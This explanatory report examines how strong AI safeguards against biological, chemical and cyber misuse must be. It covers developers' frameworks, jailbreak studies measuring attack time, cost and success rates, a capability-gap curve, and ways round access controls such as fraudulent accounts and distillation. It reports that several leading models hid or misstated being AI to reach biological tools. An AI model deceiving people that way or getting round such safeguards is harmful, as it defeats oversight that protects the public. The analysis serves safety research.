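Neither study establishes how strong safeguards must be for the models of late 2026. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025. The analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues makes it likely that the requirement has risen since then, but it tested only the advice models give. It is still unknown how much of the better advice a novice could turn into finished laboratory work.

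### What the developers' frameworks require

Each developer ties its safeguards to its capability thresholds rather than working out the required strength from an uplift ratio. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still in force in December 2026. The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remains the foundation of the company's approach. The framework uses two levels, High and Critical, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in version 3.1 since April, covers Google DeepMind's models.

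| Developer | Threshold for biological and chemical weapons | What the safeguards must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon of a known type | Filters at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, plus continual testing for jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Higher: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Protections at least as strong as for the lower threshold, covering more kinds of use |
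| OpenAI | High: could amplify existing paths to severe harm | Risks "sufficiently minimized" before deployment |
| OpenAI | Critical: could open unprecedented new paths to severe harm | Risks "sufficiently minimized" during development as well |
| Google | Tracked: material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | Remaining risk at "an acceptable level" |
| Google | Critical: additional expected harm on a severe scale | The same, supported by a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |

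Anthropic's higher threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It assumes the attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that, without the model's help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In the formula, such a team raises D, the damage per success, while a model past the lower threshold mainly raises N and u by making known weapons accessible to more people.

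For its lower threshold, Anthropic compares new filters with its first ones. This stops the company from weakening its protection, but it doesn't make the protection increase as the model becomes more capable. This standard also helps only where the filters are running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap when they weren't running.

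At the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends to the industry that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. For its own models at that level, it promises only protections "at least as strong" as the existing ones, extended to more uses. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard on its own, because a developer that paused while others went ahead might leave the world less safe.

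Google's framework sets a fixed baseline only for the critical level itself. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account what other public models can do. If a competitor offers a similar model with few safeguards, Google considers the risk added by its own model likely to be low, so a model past the threshold can still need only a weak filter. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked level but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement.

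Google also sets "alert thresholds", which should warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. They work like the triggers in the Dutch planning method. OpenAI acted on a similar principle in June 2025, when it set out stronger safeguards and security controls as its models approached the High level for biology. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not yet specified its response for the Critical level.

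OpenAI and Google also have thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has none, an omission the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### Anthropic's biological judgements in 2026

Anthropic calls its two biological and chemical thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. In the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. In November 2026 the company judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. It had reached the same conclusion about the previous version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

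These judgements depend largely on exercises in which people work with the model. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic based most of its conclusion on such exercises with experts and non-experts. The model failed to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas, or technical guidance with realistic confidence.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes mixed results from the exercises for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas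 were.

The time saved rose by almost 80% between two models released at most a few months apart, while feasibility stayed low. Anthropic's models therefore appear to be approaching the threshold quickly by the first measure, but to have moved little by the second. Anthropic has not said what score on either measure would count as crossing the threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but asks what higher number would have changed it. Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around the failures that hold these models back, and a step change to follow, but is not convinced that Anthropic's method would detect it in advance.

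The laboratory trial gives some support to this worry. The models helped with most of the steps, but their bad advice on one task kept the results down. When a later model stops making that critical mistake, its help with the other steps can improve the results, and uplift can rise quickly after seeming flat for a long time. If poor judgement is the last thing keeping Anthropic's models below CB-2, the required strength of their safeguards could rise just as quickly. But the evidence is indirect because nobody has yet observed such a jump, and the models may have several weaknesses that will disappear one at a time.

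*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes keeping the present thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which bottlenecks a model has removed. Anthropic already acts before a model meets a threshold. When it released Mythos 5, it judged that the model met only CB-1 but introduced protective measures in response to both thresholds.

A developer can also move a threshold by rewriting it. In May 2026 Anthropic revised CB-2, saying that the new wording better tracked the threat of concern. Mowshowitz objects that the definition now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other ways a model could help develop a novel weapon. A model that helped in one of those other ways would add the same risk without triggering the CB-2 safeguards.

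### Does any framework give a number?

None of the three frameworks states in numbers how hard a safeguard must be to defeat. A developer could meet the requirement to make the risk "acceptable" or "sufficiently minimized" with a filter that takes an expert 50 hours to defeat, or with one that takes 5,000 hours. Anthropic's recommendation that its safeguards be "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent" at least describes what an attacker should be unable to do, but it doesn't specify how difficult this should be or for which attackers.

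The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold safety buffer, measured in the scale of training, between the models the company had tested and the capability threshold. The buffer concerned how early to act and did not specify how strong the safeguards should be. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024, admitting that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not confidently make such predictions.

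Anthropic argues against detailed requirements today because it found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. It now prefers to ask what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. That is reasonable when it is uncertain which safeguards will work, but a requirement could limit the risk, or set a minimum amount of effort that attackers would need, without prescribing any particular control. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would like third parties to decide.

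Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a more measurable goal. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. It reported success in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it ran between April and September. The comparison measures how well Anthropic can search for weaknesses, but it does not set a minimum for how much work an attacker should need to find one.

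A numerical requirement could specify the minimum number of expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak, with a separate figure for each capability level and class of attacker. The uplift studies are too imprecise to set those figures well. The strict limit in the example requires a filter to remove 75% of the uplift if the ratio is 1.4 and 94% if it is 2.6, and both ratios are within the range that Hong and colleagues found. Even so, publishing a range of required hours would let outsiders compare it with the time that red teams take.

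## How well do refusals and filters hold against more capable attackers?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of government testing, in which experts found universal jailbreaks in every AI system they examined. Finding one took 10 minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Some safeguards have therefore become much stronger while attackers' AI also improved. Researchers disagree about whether this is because more capable models are harder to break, which would give developers some protection with each new model, or because of developers' efforts, in which case the protection would last only as long as those efforts continue.

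### Hours, dollars and success rates

The time experts need to break a safeguard is the most direct measure of its strength, because it approximates how long the safeguard would delay an attacker. But the result also depends on the red team's skill and luck. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies (2025) calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

The testers may also know more than a real attacker would. When the institute tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave it access the public does not have, including to versions of the models that don't refuse, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. An outsider with the same skill would probably need longer to get past the safeguards.

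Estimating the cost of a jailbreak in dollars makes models easier to compare, because a tester can run the same attacks on each model and calculate the average amount an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The research nonprofit FAR.AI uses this measure. It explains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its figures assume the attacker has FAR.AI's own software, and that they show how hard a jailbreak is to find rather than what anyone would pay for one.

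A success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack works. Researchers can measure it automatically for hundreds of models and attackers, but a low rate can look safer than it is. If 2.9% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts. At 0.3%, reaching an even chance takes 231 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and developers can ban accounts that keep trying.

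Persistence also helps attackers more against some models than others, even when the models resist single messages about equally well. In a study of 15 models by the networking company Cisco, about 2% of attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded when the attacker could send only one message, and 11% succeeded when the attacker could continue the conversation. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rate rose from about 3% to 25%.

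### From ten minutes to seven hours

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of safeguards against biological misuse, an expert got past the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes, because they only had to find and apply a public jailbreak. The newer system required a new jailbreak, which took 7 hours to develop, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

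Its other comparisons, some of them from Davies's talk, show how uneven the progress has been:

| What the testers compared | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, for other harmful requests and for biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from two developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

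The same model can be 30 times harder to break for biology than for other subjects. One reason is that a developer may build a filter only for biology and rely on the model's own refusals for everything else. A subject is also easier to defend when few people have a harmless reason to ask about it, because a strict filter then annoys few customers.

Seven hours is little time for an attacker who plans to spend months on a weapon, so much of the protection comes from how few such attackers have an expert's skill. Attackers who get past the safeguards lose little accuracy. The institute's jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

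Safeguards against cyberattacks held for about as long in 2026. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. With GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

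In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As attackers automate more of the search for jailbreaks, hours of human work become a less complete measure of a safeguard's strength, and testers will also have to count computing costs.

### A jailbreak for $58

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI assembled 1,500 attacks, mostly from publicly known building blocks. They put together 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. In July 2026, they tested these attacks with up to 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

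| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The cost of finding a universal jailbreak depends on how often a random attack works. An attacker would have to try about 16 random attacks to find one for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues convert rates like these into dollar costs after correcting for attacks that largely duplicate each other. A universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that only had to work for cyberattacks cost $24.

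The attacker's skill makes a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones, so the prices in the table are for an attacker who knows very little. The success counts are probably too low, because when Timm and colleagues compared their automatic scoring with human judgement on 600 attempts, it missed 24% of the real successes and counted only 2% of the failures as successes.

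Grok 4.5 was better protected than Grok 4.3 only in biology, where the number of universal jailbreaks among the expert-chosen attacks fell from 10 to none. A general improvement in the model's ability would probably have helped in all five areas, so this suggests that the developer worked on biology in particular.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the result applies only to fixed attacks, which the testers prepare in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Adaptive attacks require far more resources, but they can be especially effective against the most robust models. That probably explains why the institute's experts could break GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 within hours, even though all 1,500 fixed attacks failed on both.

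According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak for a narrow part of hacking. If testers find no jailbreak, how much that proves therefore depends on what they tried.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found combination of common techniques can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet the standard with defences that competitors have publicly described and already use.

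The Minimal Standard sets the same floor for safeguard strength, S(a), for every model. This is practical because a developer can check whether a model meets the standard without estimating the required strength, R(c). But a very capable model could meet the standard and still be past its tipping point. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks, defences and capabilities change. To prevent misuse as well as carelessness, the standard would have to rise at least as fast as R(c).

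### The models of November 2026

Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such tests, publishes results for newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The chance that a single attempt gets help with biological weapons is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons the figures are 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7%. OpenAI's models still resist misuse better than Google's, but the tests differ too much to show whether the gap has narrowed since July. Getting help in one attempt is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on three quarters of all requests.

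In one of Gray Swan's public contests, held over two weeks in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break more than 20 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Almost three quarters of the participants never broke a model. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training techniques for the improvement. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI also had the model tested inside and outside the company and fixed the weaknesses found. Astra is also the more capable model, so these figures alone don't show how much of the improvement came from greater capability and how much from OpenAI's work on safeguards.

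### The capability-gap curve

Panfilov and colleagues varied the attacker's capability by having AI models attack other AI models. They removed the refusals from 22 attacker models and tested them against 29 targets, which gave more than 600 pairs. Each attacker worked through 50 harmful requests with four automated methods and had up to 25 attempts per request. For each pair, they recorded the success rate of the best method.

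They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects. Because scores can't go above 1, they converted them into log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the scale near the top. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, and a score of 0.9 becomes 2.2. The capability gap d is the attacker's score minus the target's, both in log-odds. For a typical target,

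log-odds of success = 1.73d − 0.79

Plotted as a percentage against d, the success rate forms an S-curve. When attacker and target are equally capable, d is 0 and the odds of success are e^(−0.79) = 0.45, which is a success rate of about 31%. An attacker one unit ahead succeeds on 72% of requests, and an attacker one unit behind succeeds on 7%.

Setting the highest tolerable success rate and solving for d gives the tipping point. A rate of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, so d = (−2.94 + 0.79)/1.73, or about −1.25, which means the target's log-odds must exceed the attacker's by about 1.25. A target that scores 0.85 has log-odds of 1.73 (the match with the slope is a coincidence), so the attacker's limit is 1.73 − 1.25 = 0.48. The target's refusals become inadequate once attackers have models that score above the equivalent of this limit, about 0.62.

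| Tolerated success rate | Lead the target needs | Attacker's score at the tipping point, target at 0.85 | The same, target at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

A more capable target withstands better attackers if the limit stays the same, but it may also need a stricter limit. If the limit tightens from 5% to 1% as the target improves from 0.85 to 0.90, the tipping point falls from 0.62 to 0.50, because the required strength has risen faster than the model's resistance.

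The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62, so a target scoring 0.85 was right at the 5% limit. The UK AI Security Institute cites outside estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. Once an attacker's model is as capable as the target, the success rate on the curve is 31%, far above any of the limits in the table.

Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to predict human attackers' success, assuming that a person would score 0.898. The predicted success rate is about 49% against a target that scores 0.85, and it falls to 5% only when the target scores about 0.97. If the prediction is right, human red teams will eventually find few jailbreaks in the most capable models. A developer who relied on those teams could miss jailbreaks that an attacker with better AI would find.

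### How far the curve can be trusted

The curve applies only to attacks in which an AI model imitates the methods of human red-teamers. These automated attackers start over with each request, whereas a person who finds a weakness can use it again on the next one. Panfilov and colleagues found that better attack methods allow an attacker to overcome a larger capability gap.

The target models are old by now, with the newest, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dating from early 2025. The typical curve also leaves out the four models that resisted best for their capability, all early versions of Meta's Llama. Panfilov and colleagues think unusually heavy safety training made these models more resistant to attack than their scores would suggest. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

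There is little data at the low success rates that matter most for safety. With 50 requests per pair, a 5% success rate means two or three successes, and the lowest rate above zero is 2%. Panfilov and colleagues report that success rates did not exceed 20% for targets that led by more than 3.5, whereas the curve gives about 0.1%. The 1% row of the table is therefore much less certain than the others.

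Top models also score near the benchmark's maximum. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.91 changes its log-odds almost three times as much as raising it from 0.62 to 0.63, so a small error in a top model's score noticeably shifts the tipping point. To apply the method to the models of late 2026, researchers would need a harder test and new estimates of both constants.

That test might also need to cover different skills. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in psychology, philosophy and other social sciences than with their scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion and insight into people help an attacker. This is weak evidence because the correlation is high for every subject, but a model that improves only at mathematics may not become a much better attacker.

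A safeguard that keeps the success rate at 5% does not necessarily remove 95% of the uplift. An attacker may need dozens of answers, and the few requests that succeed could be either the least useful or the critical ones.

### Capability or effort?

In the institute's data, more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better than less capable ones. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public contest it had run with Gray Swan. R² was 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand a situation well enough that nobody could talk them into giving harmful answers, but credits the large gains in resistance to targeted investment, such as separate filters and additional training.

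Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer relationship. After they excluded the four early Llama models, the target's capability accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest success rate any attacker achieved.

Differences between the attackers could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The contest's attacks came from people who could experiment and learn, whereas the most capable targets in the other study faced only attackers weaker than themselves. But even with a human attacker at 0.898, the curve gives a success rate of 91% against a target at 0.60 and 49% against one at 0.85, a large enough drop to show up in a contest.

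Differences in defences probably matter more. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety instructions and excluded the models with the heaviest safety training, so the remaining targets differed less in other ways and the effect of capability was easier to see. Commercial developers differ greatly in how much they invest in defences, which can hide any effect of capability.

Suppose that the curve is correct for every model, and that effort and chance add variation unrelated to capability. By a rough calculation, R² would fall to 0.097 if effort and chance spread the models' log-odds of success about three times as widely as capability does. A spread this large is plausible for products whose attack times range from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

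The 83% may also overstate the effect of capability. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers have usually learned more about safety training by the time they build them. Panfilov and colleagues would have preferred to measure the computing spent on safety training. Developers rarely disclose it, so the researchers used general capability as a stand-in for how well a model can defend itself. Some of the protection that appears to come from capability may therefore come from the effort developers put into safety training.

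Cisco reported, however, that switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks in conversation by about 45 percentage points. Reasoning before answering gives the model more time to recognise a harmful request, so the drop may be a benefit of greater capability. But the developer may also have trained the two modes differently, so the cause is uncertain.

The best evidence that effort matters comes from a case in which capability barely changed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early version of the model with its biological filters switched off. When testers asked for help getting past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same test. Its score on a test of virology knowledge was only about three percentage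 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and by November 6 OpenAI had supplied an updated version that refused every request. Refusals had fallen from 100% to 2% and then returned to 100% within days, which a three-point change in knowledge can't explain. None of the requests attempted a jailbreak, so the case shows how much refusals depend on training but doesn't measure how well they resist an attack. The versions with filters refused everything throughout, so the public would have been protected as long as nobody got past the filters.

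In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Davies and Panfilov are partly discussing different capabilities. The institute's figures compare targets, and suggest that a model's own capability, c, does little to protect it. The slope of 1.73 comes mainly from trying different attackers on the same target, so it measures the effect of the attackers' capability, a. The institute's data don't contradict the finding that better attackers succeed more often. A given safeguard therefore probably weakens as attackers' AI improves, and making the target model more capable adds little resistance.

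### What effort does to a tipping point

If effort matters this much, a tipping point has to be stated for a given amount of it. The curve can be extended with a term e for the protection that effort adds:

log-odds of success = 1.73d − 0.79 − e

Suppose a developer's work cuts attackers' odds of success tenfold, which makes e equal to 2.3. With a limit of 5%, a target model that scores 0.85 then holds until attackers score about 0.86, instead of 0.62, so its refusals withstand attackers as capable as the model itself.

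OpenAI's reported improvement is close to this size. The attack success rate fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which cuts the odds of success by a factor of about 7.5. On the curve, a target at 0.85 would have to improve to about 0.95 to get the same result from capability alone. The comparison is only illustrative, because OpenAI used different attacks and the factor of 7.5 includes any gain from Astra being more capable.

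Automated searches for jailbreaks are expensive. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on them for GPT-5.6, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI can afford this, but a smaller developer with an equally capable model may not be able to.

A filter can become weaker relative to the model it protects if the model improves and the filter stays the same. The filter is often a smaller and less capable system, so as the model gets better, there will be more inputs that the model understands and the filter does not. The UK AI Security Institute gives this as a reason why some more capable systems may be easier to attack. In the definition of a tipping point, S then falls as c rises, while R(c) goes up.

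A developer who puts old safeguards on a new model should therefore not rely on the curve's result that more capable models withstand better attackers. If c adds nothing to resistance, an attacker scoring 0.62 still succeeds 5% of the time against a 0.90 model with the safeguards of a 0.85 model, and the limit may have to be stricter than 5%.

The effort needed to get past a model's safeguards can also change after release, and outsiders notice only if they test repeatedly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models' refusals stayed about the same from early October to early November, but the share of harmless biology questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That change helps users and may not have made harmful answers easier to get. Still, a measurement of safeguard strength at launch may be out of date a month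 later.

In two years of testing, Davies's team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress, and Davies expects this to continue wherever determined people keep trying.

How well a developer's safeguards prevent misuse also depends on how much effort its competitors put into theirs. An attacker who fails to break GPT-5.6 Sol can spend $58 to break Grok 4.5 instead. If Grok is capable enough for the task, it effectively counts as one of the unprotected models that determine o, the capability anyone can get without having to bypass a safeguard, even though its weights are secret and it has its own refusals.

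## When do access controls stop keeping a capability from misusers?

Access controls are especially vulnerable to attackers who get the capability elsewhere, because they work only while the people they turn away have no other source. More capable AI gives those people more options, and for biological tools, researchers have measured how much AI agents can already do.

### How access control works

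Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs, such as a protein with a given shape. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sorts them into four risk levels. A tool ranks higher if it has more abilities that would help with misuse. It can rank higher still if it was trained on new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or can work across many organisms.

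Who should get access also depends on whether users receive the full model or a hosted service. A developer who hands over the full model permanently loses control of it. With a hosted service, users send requests to the developer's computers and receive only the results. The developer can monitor how people use the tool, so Carter and Butchello allow easier access.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use the hosted service |
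|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

The checks become stricter as these conditions do. To confirm that a user is legitimate, a developer can verify their email address and their affiliation with a relevant institution. If the user also needs a reason for access, the developer may hold a video call or request official identification, and review the user's publications. If access is for a specific project, the developer can examine funding documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. After approval, the developer can track the number and pattern of the user's requests and follow up on anything unusual. Carter and Butchello consider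 many of these monitoring methods underdeveloped.

Stricter checks also turn away more legitimate users. Requiring proof of legitimacy tends to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. This limits how far a developer can tighten the checks while still serving the tool's intended users.

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, for the cybersecurity abilities of its general models. Approved users get fewer refusals when they ask for help with defensive security work. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. Individuals can apply for the lower tier, Blue, but with a few exceptions, the higher tier, Red, is open only to approved organisations. Approved users may not resell their access or extend it to their own customers.

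| Models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
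| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The same Blue approval thus unlocks less on newer models. OpenAI apparently judged its lighter vetting adequate for GPT-6 Sol but not for GPT-6 Astra, which is what outsiders would see if that vetting stopped being adequate at a capability level between the two. OpenAI may instead be cautious about recent releases, and it may move these models to the Blue tier once it has more experience with them.

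Approved users can also become misusers or lose control of their accounts. Organisations that apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* must confirm that they have controls against insider misuse, such as regular access reviews, and a named person in charge of those controls. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic relies partly on its own monitoring and, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, keeps data from that restricted model for 30 days by default to check it for safety.

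### The cheapest way round

Identity checks, approved purposes and monitoring all apply at the developer's own service. Someone the developer turns away might still get in under a false identity, train a copy of the model on its answers, or rebuild the tool from published descriptions. An attacker will usually choose whichever costs least, so the strength of the access control is

S(a) = min(cost of a false identity, cost of copying, cost of rebuilding)

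Each cost can fall as the capability of the attackers' AI, a, rises. If rebuilding a tool costs $30 and a convincing false identity costs $5,000, the access control's strength is $30, and stricter identity checks won't raise it. For a tool whose weights are already public, the strength is close to zero from the start.

An access control becomes inadequate when even a small share of would-be misusers get around it. Anterola and colleagues estimated that exposure to a model like Mythos Preview would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Suppose that exposure is the share of would-be misusers who get the capability, and that vetting wrongly approves 1% of them. If a share w of the rest get it some other way, the total is 0.01 + 0.99w, which stays below 0.015 only if w is less than about 0.5%, or one in 200 of the people turned away. Even with perfect vetting, the limit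 would be about one in 67.

### False identities

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described campaigns in which three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, despite restrictions on access from their region. That averages roughly 670 messages per account, which would not be unusual for a busy legitimate customer.

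The accounts were on a service open to the public, so the case shows that light checks fail against companies with money and staff. We can't infer from it how often a false applicant would get through a programme like Daybreak, and OpenAI's public description of the programme gives no error rate.

Better AI probably makes an applicant's paperwork easier to fake, since a model can write a plausible research plan and build a website for an invented company within minutes. Checks that depend on documents would then weaken first. Calling someone the developer already knows at the applicant's institution should stay reliable longer, but it takes staff time, and Carter and Butchello note that many academic developers have neither the money nor the people for it.

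A request may also come from an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself. Some of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed expected a hosted service with basic identity checks to help keep such agents out. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that barriers inside the tool itself do not help keep current agents out, largely because several leading models hid or misstated the fact that they were AI systems.

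### Copying a model from its answers

The three companies wanted Claude's answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. When an outsider distils a model without permission, the copy gains some of the original's abilities, but the original developer cannot control the copy's safeguards or who uses it.

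In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the companies Anthropic had identified. The agencies reported that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and assessed that this made the companies' own models significantly faster and cheaper to develop.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, also reports such activity, in this case an attempt to extract protected reasoning, the internal record a model produces as it works through a task. The earliest activity OpenAI found dated from the first week of July, almost three months before the announcement. Monitoring can therefore stop a campaign only after it has collected useful material.

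Copying a model weakens its access controls if the copy includes the abilities that the developer withholds from the public. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that an open model trained on a safeguarded model's outputs closed about 40% of its gap to an unrestricted leading model in a hazardous area of chemistry. The effect grew with the leading model's capability.

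If the same is true in other areas, a more capable model is also a better source for copies, so its access controls become less effective even if the attackers' own AI stays the same. Restricting one version of a model would also only partly protect its abilities if the public can use another version with safeguards. But 40% is well short of a full copy, and the figure comes from a single area.

Developers can make distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99%. If the data collected per account fell by that much, a company would need 10 to 100 times as many accounts to collect the same amount, or between 240,000 and 2.4 million for a campaign the size of the one Anthropic described in February. The defences can't recover data that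 distillers already have. They also protect only the developers who install them, and distillers can choose among several leading models.

### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Large general models cost too much for most attackers to rebuild. Many biological tools are far smaller, but rebuilding one used to take a skilled team. Dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that three graduate students later took four months to build Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3.

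Righetti and colleagues expect coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, to lower this barrier much further. In their small test, an AI engineer with no background in biology used one to partly undo a safeguard in a public biological model. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. The model's improvement on new examples was not statistically significant, and the researchers consider the risk from this model low because other public models do better. They conclude that safeguards based on the assumption that "coding is hard" may not last long.

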